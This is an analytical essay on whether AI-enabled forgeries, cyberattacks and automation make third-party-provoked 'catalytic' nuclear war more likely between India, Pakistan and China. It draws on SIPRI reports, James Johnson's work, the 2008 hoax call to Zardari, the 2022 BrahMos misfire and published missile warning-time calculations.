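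### Who would want such a war?

Maaike Verbruggen, a Dutch researcher at the Institute for European Studies in Brussels, describes how AI could produce fake satellite images that would fool armed forces as well as the public, for example by showing mobile missile launchers on the move. Networks of automated accounts could then spread the story and make the demand for retaliation look larger than it was. She does not say who might do this.

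Malinda Meegoda, of the Lakshman Kadirgamar Institute in Colombo, comes closer to describing a catalytic war. In his scenario, a non-state group acquires a cyberweapon like Stuxnet and disrupts a civilian or military facility. The victim mistakes this for a deliberate attack by another state, and the dispute escalates into a nuclear crisis. Meegoda says such a group could realistically acquire the weapon. But Liu Yangyue pointed out in the East Asian volume that a strategic cyberattack also requires rehearsals and good intelligence about the target, which a group does not get by copying the code. Better AI could reduce that obstacle.

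Roy mentions that states might supply autonomous weapons to insurgents or terrorists. This would complicate attribution in a different way. Indian investigators might correctly identify the group that launched a drone and still not know whether Pakistan had ordered the attack, only supplied the drone, or had nothing to do with it.

In his closing chapter, Topychkanov observes that nobody had answered the question of who would want to use cyber means to provoke a war between nuclear-armed states. Some participants in Colombo doubted that terrorists would use AI in this way. The lack of an answer seriously weakens the case that there is a risk of catalytic war in the strict sense. It matters less for the broad sense, because Meegoda's hackers may want only to shut down a power station.

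### Satellite images and reassurance

Several contributors also expect AI to make war less likely. Topychkanov suggests that software for analysing satellite images could help China, India and Pakistan interpret one another's actions correctly. A government has less reason to mobilise if it can see that its neighbour's troops have stayed in barracks. He also suggests an agreement on cooperative aerial monitoring, similar to the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries in Europe and North America allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. Recent images would also help a government check whether a leaked picture of a missile base was genuine.

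The same images can also show an attacker where to aim. They are most reassuring to a state that is confident its own weapons would survive an attack, and according to Sial, Pakistan lacks that confidence. Topychkanov saw no near-term prospect of cooperative measures because relations among the three governments were too poor.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, SIPRI's final report on the project, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) also point out that image-recognition software needs large amounts of good training data, that an adversary can corrupt those data, and that nobody has a reliable mathematical method for verifying deep neural networks. A government that distrusts its neighbour may therefore also distrust the software's output.

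### The final report of June 2020

Boulanin and colleagues expected armed forces to bring AI into nuclear systems slowly and steadily. They found it hard to imagine AI alone as the determining trigger for nuclear use, and thought political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much.

Boulanin and colleagues also suggest that AI's effect on stability might depend on the balance of power. A dominant state that uses AI to improve its nuclear forces may undermine a weaker state's deterrent and reduce stability, while a weaker state that does so may narrow the gap and increase stability. This reasoning works reasonably well for two countries, but India is weaker than China and, at least in conventional forces, stronger than Pakistan. The same Indian improvement could therefore make India's relationship with China more stable and its relationship with Pakistan less stable. Boulanin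 and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation becomes more complex with several nuclear powers, but they do not work through such a case in their summary.

The dangers they describe vary by region:

- In the Euro-Atlantic area, experts thought Western governments would not seriously consider putting nuclear weapons on fully autonomous vehicles. They were less sure about Russia, which was developing the Poseidon, an autonomous underwater vehicle that could carry a nuclear weapon.
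- In East Asia, Chinese experts worried about the safety of their few missile submarines and about precise American conventional strikes. North Korea's insecurity might tempt it to automate its nuclear command.
- In South Asia, India and Pakistan might rely more on nuclear weapons if they could not keep up with the leading powers in AI. Participants in both Asian workshops discussed whether China or India might abandon no first use.

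Naval experts were extremely sceptical that autonomous vehicles could find submarines in the open ocean, where water distorts the signals that sensors rely on. But the vehicles could watch narrow passages that submarines have to travel through, which is a greater problem for a country with few submarines, such as China or India. Even before any of this technology works, a state that believes a rival's AI will one day threaten its deterrent may build more weapons or put existing ones on higher alert.

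Boulanin and colleagues divide their scenarios for nuclear escalation into accidental, inadvertent and deliberate. Third-party provocation is not a separate type and appears in neither their executive summary nor the four measures recommended there, but it could lead to any of the three. A hacker who caused an unauthorised launch would produce accidental escalation, while a forger who convinced India that Pakistan was about to attack might produce a deliberate Indian strike. When discussing North Korea, they do warn that hacking or spoofing (feeding a system false signals) could make people lose control of uncrewed nuclear weapons. A third party could in principle do either.

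The final report recommends raising awareness of the risks, building confidence through greater openness, working together on the problems AI poses and its uses in arms control, and agreeing limits on AI in nuclear forces. These measures mainly concern what nuclear-armed states do with their own technology, but better communication between rivals might also help them expose an outsider's forgery.

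### The shift to conventional forces in 2025

By 2025 SIPRI was paying closer attention to AI outside nuclear forces. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, published that June, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examine two conventional military uses of AI that could push a crisis towards nuclear war: decision-support systems and autonomy in weapons that could destroy nuclear forces.

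A decision-support system can influence a commander without recommending an attack. The way it arranges information may make one conclusion seem obvious, and a commander under pressure may have no time to question it. Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI is better at solving puzzles, such as calculating where a missile will land, than at working out what an enemy intends. Attribution after a suspected third-party attack involves both tasks. Software that accurately traces a drone's route may still be unreliable for determining whether a government ordered the flight.

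They think large and varied nuclear arsenals will probably remain fairly secure against autonomous weapons, but the smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. Destroying these forces would still take substantial conventional or nuclear strength, because AI can help find a launcher but a weapon has to hit it. This lends some support to Sial's fears. Chernavskikh and Palayer think proximity may discourage a state from attacking its neighbour, because of fallout, but also presses it to respond quickly, because flight times are short.

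Little of this was new to SIPRI. In 2020 Verbruggen had argued that the effects of AI went far beyond nuclear weapons, and Topychkanov had put surveillance and combat drones on the lower rungs of his ladder. The larger change is in what AI's absence from nuclear forces implies. In 2020 Topychkanov could cite the slow introduction of AI into strategic weapons as a reason to expect it to play a minor role. That reason is much weaker if AI in conventional forces can also hasten a nuclear crisis.

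The 2025 paper mostly leaves out catalytic war. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that conflicts with several participants are easier to misread, and that adversaries could corrupt the data that military AI depends on. An outsider could corrupt the same data, and a commander who received the resulting warning might be unable to tell that anyone had tampered with it.

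## Forged threats and the argument that AI revives catalytic war

Senior Pakistani officials have at least twice believed forged threats attributed to other nuclear-armed states, one made by telephone in 2008 and the other published on a website in 2016. Both times, the supposed author denied making the threat within about a day of Pakistan's reaction. Neither forger needed AI. Johnson argues that AI gives third parties new ways to deceive nuclear-armed states, making catalytic war more plausible. These two cases and the 2019 India–Pakistan crisis give some idea of how much would have to change for a forgery to start a war.

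### The call to President Zardari

On 26 November 2008, gunmen from the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba began attacking hotels, a railway station and other targets in Mumbai. Two nights later, a man called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and introduced himself as Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory language and threatened military action unless Pakistan moved immediately against the people he held responsible.

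Zardari's staff put the man through when they should have taken a number, consulted the foreign ministry and called back. Many people in the presidency then concluded that India was preparing for war. The prime minister's advisers told him to hurry back to the capital, the air force chief's plane fetched the foreign minister from Delhi, and fighter jets patrolled with live ammunition. Security officials told reporters that tens of thousands of troops might move from the Afghan border to the Indian one. A diplomat who knew about the calls confirmed the newspaper's story to Reuters. The reported alert involved the air force, not the nuclear forces, but Pakistan plans to deliver some nuclear weapons by aircraft, and India could have misread the preparations.

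Pakistani officials appealed to the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Many of the US officials who dealt with the crisis were away from Washington for Thanksgiving, according to interviews by the Stimson Center, an American research organisation. One of them, a National Security Council staff member who was travelling, first heard of the threat from a foreign diplomat. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, could not reach Mukherjee by phone and began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was about to attack. When they finally spoke, he pointed out that he was in Calcutta, where he was unlikely to be if India were preparing for war. The alarm had subsided by late Saturday evening, about 24 hours after the threatening call.

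American diplomats took longer to establish what had happened. On 1 December, an official in India's foreign ministry told the US embassy that Mukherjee had telephoned Zardari. India's national security adviser contradicted her the same day. In a cable of 4 December, which the New Zealand website Scoop published as *Mumbai Terror Attacks* (2008), the embassy said it now believed no such call had taken place. It suspected that the official had seen talking points prepared in case Zardari rang and had assumed that a conversation followed. Asking the supposed sender's own ministry is the obvious way to expose a forgery, but the Americans first got a false confirmation. By then it did little harm, but it could have done a great deal on the night of the call.

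In her memoir, as recounted in NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab*, Rice says Mukherjee told her that Pakistan's foreign minister had misunderstood his stern words in a real conversation between the two men. She recalls Mukherjee admitting he had said that Pakistan was leaving India no choice but war. Indian officials maintained that he had made no threats. If Rice is right, Pakistan was reacting to a real warning as well as a fake one, and nobody can say how much of the alarm the hoax caused.

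### Who made the call

Each side blamed the other. Caller ID had shown a Delhi number, and some senior diplomats and intelligence officials suspected someone inside India's foreign ministry. Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, told Dawn that staff had verified the call and that it came from an official Indian line. Mukherjee, also quoted in Dawn, accused people in Pakistan of using the affair to distract from the origins of the Mumbai attack.

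A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported a different explanation from unnamed investigators. They said Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant held over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, had called Mukherjee's office the same night posing as Zardari. He had allegedly used a smuggled mobile phone with a British SIM card in a jail in Hyderabad, Pakistan. The investigators said Indian staff had started checking the caller's identity, and concluded that the call from the Delhi number was part of that check. If so, a reasonable attempt by India to verify the caller produced the evidence that misled Pakistan.

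This account is plausible, but it rests on anonymous sources, and the army's spokesman did not believe their claim that Sheikh had also got through to the army chief. If it is true, this episode is the closest of the three to catalytic war in the strict sense, because a third party deliberately worsened a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, and one of them blamed the other and readied its aircraft. However, the investigators said only that he wanted to heighten tension, not that he wanted a nuclear war.

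Topychkanov asked in Colombo who would want to provoke such a war, but the question went unanswered. The Stimson Center's interviews suggest one answer. Bill McQuilkin, the navy captain who ran the Pentagon's crisis team, wondered whether terrorists were trying to make Pakistan deploy its nuclear weapons so that they could seize them. A group with this plan would need only an alert, but it might cause a war anyway.

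### The false story about Israel

On 20 December 2016, a website called AWDnews reported that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story contained obvious errors. The Irish Times' *Fake news story prompts Pakistan to issue nuclear threat* notes that the story attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had already left office, and appeared beside an article about Hillary Clinton staging a military coup.

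Late on 23 December, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was "a Nuclear state too". According to Egypt Independent, Israel's defence ministry responded less than a day later that Yaalon had never made the statement attributed to him. Asif then wrote that Pakistan wished to live in peace with others. NDTV reported this in the mistaken belief that both countries had threatened each other, and so repeated part of the falsehood while debunking it.

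The exchange did not bring Pakistan and Israel close to war. They have no common border, they were not in a crisis with each other, and a tweet commits a government to very little. Asif's mistake is still worrying, because he responded publicly to a website when, as defence minister, he could presumably have asked his own officials whether Israel had made the threat.

The story may also have had a political purpose. Reuters' *How Iran Spreads Disinformation Around The World* (2018) lists AWDnews among the sites of an Iranian propaganda operation. The operation used more than 70 websites to reach 15 countries and took its material from an organization that lists its headquarters as Tehran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Feeding Propaganda to Media Platforms Worldwide*. If the purpose was political, Iran would be a third party between two nuclear-armed states. But the site also published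 stories about an imaginary Clinton coup, so it may have been trying to attract readers or spread general confusion. Its place in an Iranian network is weak evidence that anyone in Tehran wanted Pakistan and Israel to fight.

### False claims after Pulwama

The crisis of February 2019 was much more violent, and a real attack started it. On 14 February, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir, and Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. On 26 February, India bombed what it said was a training camp run by the group near Balakot. Pakistan retaliated the next day, shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. It released him on 1 March.

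Social media users on both sides passed off old photographs and footage as new. One clip that supposedly showed the Balakot strike came from a video game. Fact-checkers debunked many of these items within days, but the governments' own claims lasted longer. Indian officials said the strike had killed a large number of militants, while Pakistan said the bombs had hit little but trees. Commercial satellite images soon showed the buildings of the religious school at the site still standing, but the two governments have never agreed on what happened.

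The militants were a third party in the broad sense, but they triggered this crisis with a real bomb, not forged media. False claims may even have made the crisis easier to end by reducing the pressure on leaders. Indians who believed the strike had killed hundreds could feel that their government had done enough, and Pakistanis who believed it had killed nobody had less to avenge. This explanation is only a guess about public opinion.

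In his summary for the Modern War Institute, Johnson calls the 2019 crisis a good case in point. He cites the cross-border terrorism, the growing arsenals, the implicit nuclear threats and the state of social media. He says it is easy to imagine how a motivated actor might spark an accidental nuclear crisis, but he doesn't name anyone who tried to.

### Johnson's argument of 2021

Strategists originally assumed that a third party would need a nuclear weapon to start a catalytic war. Johnson argues that a third party can increasingly do so without one, by influencing what nuclear-armed states believe or interfering with their warning systems. He considers this more accessible than acquiring a nuclear weapon or building a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material.

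He names several ways AI might help. AI-enhanced cyberattacks could target early-warning satellites and radars. Forged audio, video and satellite images could show events that never took place, and automated accounts could spread them. He also lists drones among the cheap new tools, but says less about them. He concedes that an attack on warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups for now, but he expects AI and autonomy to make one easier.

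Johnson thinks three features of modern crises would help the attacker. Nuclear command systems take in so much data that officials struggle to judge what is reliable. Governments are automating more of these systems, which may give intruders more ways in. And false information spreads through the same networks that leaders and the public use to follow a crisis. He also describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which a third party strikes both rivals and each blames the other. Each would see itself as the victim and doubt the other's denial.

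His three fictional scenarios put these elements together:

| Scenario | What the third party does | What a victim wrongly believes | How fighting starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-flag operation | A non-state group deceives two rivals in cyberspace | The other rival is responsible and is about to attack | One rival attacks first, which the other sees as unprovoked aggression |
| Fake missile movements | Someone floods social media with false images and location data during a tense period | The other side's mobile nuclear missiles are on the move | The military presses for action, and the government strikes |
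| Deepfake of commanders | A state hires hackers to forge and leak a video | The rival's commanders are planning a surprise attack | The victim strikes, and the rival escalates because it fears losing its leaders |

Of the four conditions for catalytic war, these stories cover the third party's act and the mistaken attribution in detail, but the decision to retaliate only briefly. A government receives false information, cannot disprove it, and attacks. Johnson accepts that the second scenario could end differently, for instance if software exposed the forgery or the accused state gave private reassurances. The Zardari hoax ended in roughly that way.

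### Why leaders might act anyway

Johnson uses psychology to explain why a government would attack on such thin evidence. People tend to make fast, intuitive judgments, especially when they face too much information and unfamiliar technology. In a crisis, leaders expect the worst and notice what fits their expectations. He cites research suggesting that people accept a forgery more because it agrees with what they already believe than because they are gullible. A fake can therefore succeed even when it is easy to debunk, as the AWDnews story was.

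*Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) discusses emotion in more depth. Retaliation cannot undo a nuclear attack that has already landed, so a purely rational government might see no point in retaliating. Deterrence works partly because everyone expects people to want revenge. The same desire could make a leader retaliate before investigators had finished. Johnson adds that leaders tend to overestimate their control over events and to see their adversaries as more centralised and disciplined than they are.

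That last tendency affects how leaders interpret attacks by third parties. A leader who thinks Pakistan's government tightly controls everything that happens on its territory will assume it ordered any attack by a Pakistani militant, and will see the suggestion that the militant acted alone as an excuse.

Other findings Johnson cites suggest more caution. Frightened people generally avoid risks more than angry people do. A forged threat of nuclear attack might therefore make leaders hesitate, while forged evidence of an atrocity might enrage them. Pakistan's leaders in 2008 seem to have been frightened, and they armed their aircraft, appealed to foreign governments and waited. Johnson also acknowledges that his arguments are mostly deductive, because there is little evidence about how nuclear crises escalate. He can show that hasty retaliation is psychologically possible, but not how often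 leaders would retaliate this way.

### The 2023 book

Johnson developed these ideas in *AI and the Bomb* (Oxford University Press, 2023). The reviewer in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) calls it the most important recent book on preventing nuclear war. Nuclear weapons spread to fewer countries than Cold War strategists had feared, and deterrence mostly settled into pairs of rivals. Johnson fears that AI could increase the number of players even if nobody else acquires nuclear weapons, since a state or group without them might exploit other countries' arsenals for its own ends.

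Catalytic war is one of several themes in the book. Its central model is inadvertent escalation, which it illustrates with an opening story about a nuclear war between China and the United States that no survivor can explain. The book also describes an "AI-security dilemma". In an ordinary security dilemma, one state's defensive measures frighten another into arming. Johnson argues that AI makes this worse because breakthroughs may come suddenly, civilian technology can have military uses, and companies outside government control develop much of the technology. These are good reasons to expect governments to be nervous, but they are weaker evidence that an outsider could exploit their fear.

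At a seminar for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation, James Johnson recommended authentication codes, stronger protection against cyberattacks and more dialogue between rivals. He also thought AI could improve safety and reduce human error (NTI, *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*).

### Would better forgeries have worked?

Besides Zardari's office, the 2008 hoaxer reportedly rang Mukherjee's and Rice's, and the Stimson Center reports that the same man tried to reach President Bush through the White House switchboard. Staff in New Delhi and Washington stopped him by following procedure, without having to recognise a voice.

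Voice cloning would have added little to the hoax. According to the embassy cable, Mukherjee had never spoken to Zardari by telephone, so Zardari had little to compare the caller's voice with and a passable impression was enough. A cloned voice would be more useful against leaders who talk often. Even then, an aide can usually expose a fake call by hanging up and ringing the other government on a known number. Pakistan tightened its procedures after the hoax.

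Calling back takes time, though, and somebody has to answer. Rice grew more suspicious when she had difficulty reaching Mukherjee, and an official in his ministry later gave the wrong answer. A direct line between governments helps only if officials use it and trust what they hear.

Governments can also check a forged threat against other evidence. An army about to invade moves troops, fuel and aircraft, and a forger cannot easily fake all of this at once. According to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, India's foreign secretary assured the Americans on 29 November 2008 that nobody was mobilising. Satellites and observers could check that claim. But for the first two days of the Mumbai attacks, the American task forces had little secret intelligence and took their information from CNN. One official told the Stimson Center that all their initial reporting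 came from the media. A convincing fake broadcast during that time could have entered government briefings without anyone hacking a secret network.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only hoaxes that somebody caught. An undetected forgery that made a government slightly more distrustful of its neighbour would be missing from the record. A forgery that caused a war would probably attract attention, so the record is better evidence against catastrophic deception than against deception with smaller effects.

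### Volume

AI may matter more for the number of forgeries than for their quality. If each forgery had a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of deceiving a government for long enough to matter, ten independent attempts would have almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, and a hundred would have about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because one telephone call can expose many versions of the same lie, and people become suspicious after the first few. But officials who are busy with many harmless fakes may miss a dangerous one.

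The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 is a partial test of the argument that AI revives catalytic war. Forgers used AI widely, and some of the fakes concerned Pakistan. According to the European Digital Media Observatory's *The First AI War*, false rumours claimed that Pakistan had sent Iran 750 ballistic missiles, and the supporting videos showed AI-generated lorries, some without drivers. Other AI-generated videos suggested that Pakistan might use its nuclear arsenal to defend Iran. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Senate that the country had made no statement about a nuclear strike on Israel, according to Dawn's *Disinfo on nuclear backing for Iran swiftly dispelled*. The defence minister, Khawaja Asif, who had believed the AWDnews story in 2016, also issued a denial.

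Israel did not attack Pakistan, and forged media in the India–Pakistan conflict of the previous month did not lead to nuclear war either. These cases count against the idea that a flood of convincing fakes is enough by itself to cause nuclear war. However, visual errors such as missing drivers are not a safe way to spot fakes, because image generators have improved and will make fewer of these errors. Software that detects AI-generated pictures cannot tell whether a claim is true, and genuine footage from an old war will pass its test. Corrections also don't reach everyone who saw the lie. NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences* describes a search on nuclear weapons in Romania in which the false story ranked above the denials.

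Finding out who made a forgery takes much longer than exposing it. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), by the Canadian laboratory Citizen Lab, examined a network of accounts that pushed Iranians towards revolt during the twelve-day war in June. The network had about 50 accounts on X, routinely used AI-generated images and video, and imitated real news outlets, according to CyberScoop. Citizen Lab judged that an Israeli government body or a contractor working closely with one was most likely responsible, but it published this in October, more than three months after the war ended. Israel was one of the combatants, so the case is not catalytic, but a third party could hide just as well. Governments may also use the delay to accuse their enemies. Pakistani and Indian organisations have made competing accusations, and both have an obvious interest in who is blamed. *Disinfo campaign busted*,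 from Pakistan's state news agency, Associated Press of Pakistan, alleges that Indian and Afghan operators posed as Iranians to discredit Pakistan. *From Fake Tweets to Global Headlines*, from the Indian fact-checking organisation DFRAC, accuses Pakistani accounts of inventing stories to turn Iran against India.

A government can avoid a war without identifying the forger, as long as it learns that its rival did not send the threat. In 2008 this took a day, whereas a credible suspect took a year to emerge. A forgery about a third country is harder to deal with. Mukherjee could deny having made a telephone call, but if a fake video showed China promising to fight for Pakistan, India would need to believe denials from both Beijing and Islamabad. The June 2025 fakes about Pakistan and Iran were of this type, and a denial by the supposed ally is less reassuring when the two countries really are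 partners.

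## The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not fire back. Neither a third party nor AI was involved. But for several minutes Pakistan's air force tracked an unexplained incoming missile, much as the victim of a catalytic plot might.

The case is also relevant to the common argument that missiles cross Southern Asia too fast for anyone to find out who fired them.

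### Seven minutes

Pakistan's air defence centre detected a "high speed flying object" inside India at 6:43 pm Pakistani time, according to the military statement reprinted in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). The object suddenly turned towards Pakistan. It came down near Mian Channu, in Punjab, at 6:50 pm, the military said at a press conference (Newsweek Pakistan, 2022). India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament on 15 March that the missile had launched at around 7 pm during routine maintenance and inspection (Rediff, 2022). Indian clocks are half an hour ahead of Pakistan's, so Pakistan first detected the missile at 7:13 pm Indian time, which roughly fits his account.

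The missile flew about 200 km from Sirsa, in the Indian state of Haryana, according to Janes' *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan* (2022). Covering that distance in seven minutes means an average speed of about 1,700 km/h, well above the speed of sound. The figure is rough because Pakistan rounded its times to the minute and may not have detected the missile at launch. Madhyamam's *Indian missile accidentally fell 124 km into Pakistan* (2022) attributes the 124 km in its headline to India's defence ministry, but the ministry's statement gave no distance.

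Singh did not name the missile or say which service had fired it. An unnamed Pakistani official identified it as a BrahMos, which he called nuclear-capable, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). The BrahMos, which India and Russia developed together, has a range of 300 to 500 km. *Defence Minister Addresses the Parliament on Missile Misfire into Pakistan* (2022), in the magazine Force, describes the misfired missile as a practice version. Pakistan's radar operators could not have known it was a practice version while it was in the air.

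### Two days of silence

India did not publicly explain the launch until 11 March, two days after it happened. By then Pakistan's military had briefed reporters and its Foreign Office had summoned India's chargé d'affaires. India blamed a "technical malfunction" in a 75-word statement that mentioned no call on the hotline between the two armies. Asia News Network (2022) reported that Pakistan then asked why India had failed to share the information immediately, which implies that India had not used the hotline to warn Pakistan.

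Pakistan also asked whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had handled the missile, as quoted in Business Recorder's *Pakistan demands joint probe with India over 'accidental missile fire'* (2022). The question was partly a taunt about Indian incompetence, but it was also fair. Radar showed that the missile had come from India, but could not show whether the government had ordered the launch, a crew had made a mistake, or an intruder had got into the launcher's controls.

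India's air force held three officers primarily responsible, and the central government dismissed them on 23 August, more than five months after the launch, according to Janes. Blaming the officers is hard to reconcile with the original explanation of a technical malfunction. Pakistan rejected the findings and repeated its demand for a joint investigation.

Pakistan therefore never got an explanation it accepted, but it did not retaliate. In terms of the four conditions for catalytic war, Pakistan was unsure why it had been hit but did not act in haste. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, stresses that the missile hit neither civilians nor a military target. Only one missile was fired, and the two countries were not in a crisis. Had it hit an air base in February 2019, when Pakistan was expecting Indian attacks, Pakistan's leaders would have had much more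 reason to think it was deliberate.

### How fast a ballistic missile arrives

The BrahMos is a cruise missile, which flies through the atmosphere under power. Most calculations of warning time concern ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel in the first minute or two and then coast. Three physicists, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, worked out how long such missiles would take between India and Pakistan. For short distances, the coasting time is approximately:

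T = 2√(R × d) / v

R is the Earth's radius (6,370 km), d is the distance to the target and v is the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity (11.18 km per second). The formula gives a flight time of just under six minutes for the 581 km from Pakistan's Sargodha air base to New Delhi. Mian and colleagues add a minute for the powered climb and another for re-entry, for a total of about eight minutes. The longest route they considered, 2,000 km from near Karachi to Thiruvananthapuram in southern India, takes about 13 minutes.

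A missile has to launch at a higher speed to reach a more distant target, so its flight time grows with about the square root of the distance. A target four times as far away takes only about twice as long to reach.

These times assume the most efficient path, which rises high above the atmosphere. An attacker can shorten the flight by firing a longer-range missile on a lower, flatter path. In one of the physicists' simulations, a missile able to fly nearly 1,100 km hit a target 611 km away in 312 seconds. It climbed to only 54 km, compared with 250 km when fired to its full range. The five-minute figure often quoted for the region comes from this simulation and is a realistic worst case for a surprise attack on a capital.

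The figure still holds up because the distances between the cities have not changed. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, a more recent analysis, gives five to ten minutes for Pakistan's Ababeel, a missile still in development that could carry several warheads.

### What is left to decide in

Decision time is shorter than flight time. Mian and colleagues imagined an Israeli-built Green Pine radar, a type India had bought, at Ambala in northern India. Because the Earth is curved, the radar could not detect a missile from Sargodha until 87 seconds after launch, when it had climbed to about 30 km. Operators would need roughly another 20 seconds to establish where it was heading, which would leave around 200 seconds of the 312-second flight.

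Somebody then has to check that the warning is real and tell the country's leaders. Neither India nor Pakistan publishes how long this takes, but Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, reconstructed the US procedure from interviews with former officers. The North American command that assesses missile warnings had three minutes to judge one. Passing the result up to the president took up to two more. If an Indian or Pakistani system worked at the same speed, the sum for the low path would be:

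312 seconds − 110 (detection and tracking) − 180 (assessment) − 120 (relay) = −98 seconds

The missile would land more than a minute and a half before the warning reached the prime minister. On the ordinary eight-minute path, leaders would have about one minute.

The table applies the same allowance, just under seven minutes in all, to other rivalries. The flight times for India–Pakistan and United States–Russia come from Mian and colleagues. The other times were calculated from rounded map distances, using the same physics and the efficient path, and could be off by a minute or two.

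| Rivalry | Shorter flight | Left for leaders | Longer flight | Left for leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 5 min (600 km, low path) | None | 13 min (2,000 km) | 6 min |
| China–India | 13 min (western China to Delhi, 2,000 km) | 6 min | 19 min (Delhi to Beijing, 3,800 km) | 12 min |
| Korean peninsula | 5 min (Pyongyang to Seoul, 200 km) | None | 11 min (Pyongyang to Tokyo, 1,300 km) | 4 min |
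| Taiwan Strait | 9 min (eastern China to Okinawa, 800 km) | 2 min | 17 min (eastern China to Guam, 3,000 km) | 10 min |
| United States–Russia | 10–15 min (from submarines) | 3–8 min | 30 min (from land) | 23 min |

South Korea has as little time as India and Pakistan do, since a missile from Pyongyang would reach Seoul in as few minutes as a low-flying missile from Sargodha would take to reach Delhi. But South Korea has no nuclear weapons to fire back, and North Korea's missiles would take about half an hour to reach the American president, who would decide for South Korea. China and India have much more time than India and Pakistan do.

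Leaders may have little time for discussion even when a missile's flight is long. American and Russian plans allow for launching missiles before the enemy's arrive, and sending the order and getting the missiles clear of their silos takes up some of the flight time. According to Blair, the American president would have only about ten minutes to decide, and Russian procedures allowed three.

Better sensors would add little warning time. Satellites that detect a rocket's heat could give India or Pakistan at most 30 to 60 seconds more warning than radar, whereas American and Soviet satellites gained several minutes. The New Indian Express reports that China's new satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch. The radar at Ambala would take about as long.

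### The case that short flights favour a third party

A forger or hacker only has to deceive the victim until the victim acts. In 2008, the alarm over the fake call to Pakistan's president took about a day to subside. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004) point out in *When early warning is no warning* that a false missile warning in Southern Asia would have to last only a few minutes before it could lead to nuclear retaliation. India took two days to explain the 2022 launch even though its own officers had caused it, and no investigator could identify an outside culprit in three minutes.

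Warning systems produce many false alarms even without an outsider's interference. Between 1977 and 1984, American systems generated an average of 2,598 warnings of possible missile attacks a year. About 5 per cent needed further analysis, or roughly one every three days. In 1980, officers who were supposed to reach a judgement in three minutes took eight to establish that one alarm was false, which is long enough for a missile from Sargodha to reach Delhi.

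Mian and colleagues conclude that any response to a warning in Southern Asia would have to be "predetermined and automatic". A government that has no time to consult anyone has a strong motive to let software assess the warning, and perhaps prepare the response. AI could therefore make catalytic war more likely, because an outsider who wanted to start a war would need to deceive one system rather than a group of sceptical officers.

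Even a non-nuclear automatic response can be dangerous. Mian and colleagues also consider a state that fires missile interceptors at a false target. The other side's radar might not distinguish the interceptors from an attack, in which case the original error would cause a second alarm, this time about real objects in the air.

### The case that they matter less than they seem to

All of this assumes that leaders have to decide before the missile lands, which is true only of a state that launches on warning. India's declared doctrine is to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Pakistan has made no such commitment, but it waited in 2022. Once the missile had landed without exploding, Pakistan could rule out a nuclear attack, the most frightening explanation.

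Five minutes of warning may be too short to tempt any government into launching on warning. With half an hour, the United States and the Soviet Union each built a procedure for launching its missiles before they were hit, but a government with five minutes can see that such a procedure would not work. Mian and colleagues proposed that India and Pakistan agree not to install early-warning systems, since the systems would add false alarms without adding time to think.

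This is a good answer, but it depends on each government believing that enough of its weapons and leaders would survive to retaliate. Pakistan is not confident of that. A state with this fear may disperse its missiles early in a crisis, let local commanders fire them if the capital is destroyed, or strike first. Short flight times make all three options more tempting, even before a launch. An outsider could exploit this by forging a report of enemy preparations. Leaders would have hours to check the report, but they could also panic in that time.

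AI also has less to offer on the shortest routes than its advocates might hope, because software cannot make a missile rise above the horizon sooner. If AI cut the three-minute assessment to 30 seconds, leaders would gain less than a minute on the five-minute path to decide whether to start a nuclear war. On the eight-minute path, their decision time would grow from about one minute to more than three and a half. That is an improvement if the assessment is right, but officers would lose most of the time they now use to catch mistakes. China and India have more time to begin with, so they have less reason to make that trade.

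### Warheads that are already on their missiles

Storing warheads apart from missiles is another reason for calm, because it delays a nuclear launch. Analysts long assumed that India, Pakistan and China all did this, but by 2026 that assumption was no longer safe for all of their weapons.

One reason is India's use of sealed canisters. The Federation of American Scientists' *India's Nuclear Arsenal Takes A Big Step Forward* explains that a warhead can be permanently attached to a missile stored this way, which would greatly reduce launch time. In September 2024, the Federation judged that India appeared to be "pre-mating" some of its warheads with missiles. The use of canisters does not prove this, because a sealed canister looks the same from outside whether or not its missile has a warhead.

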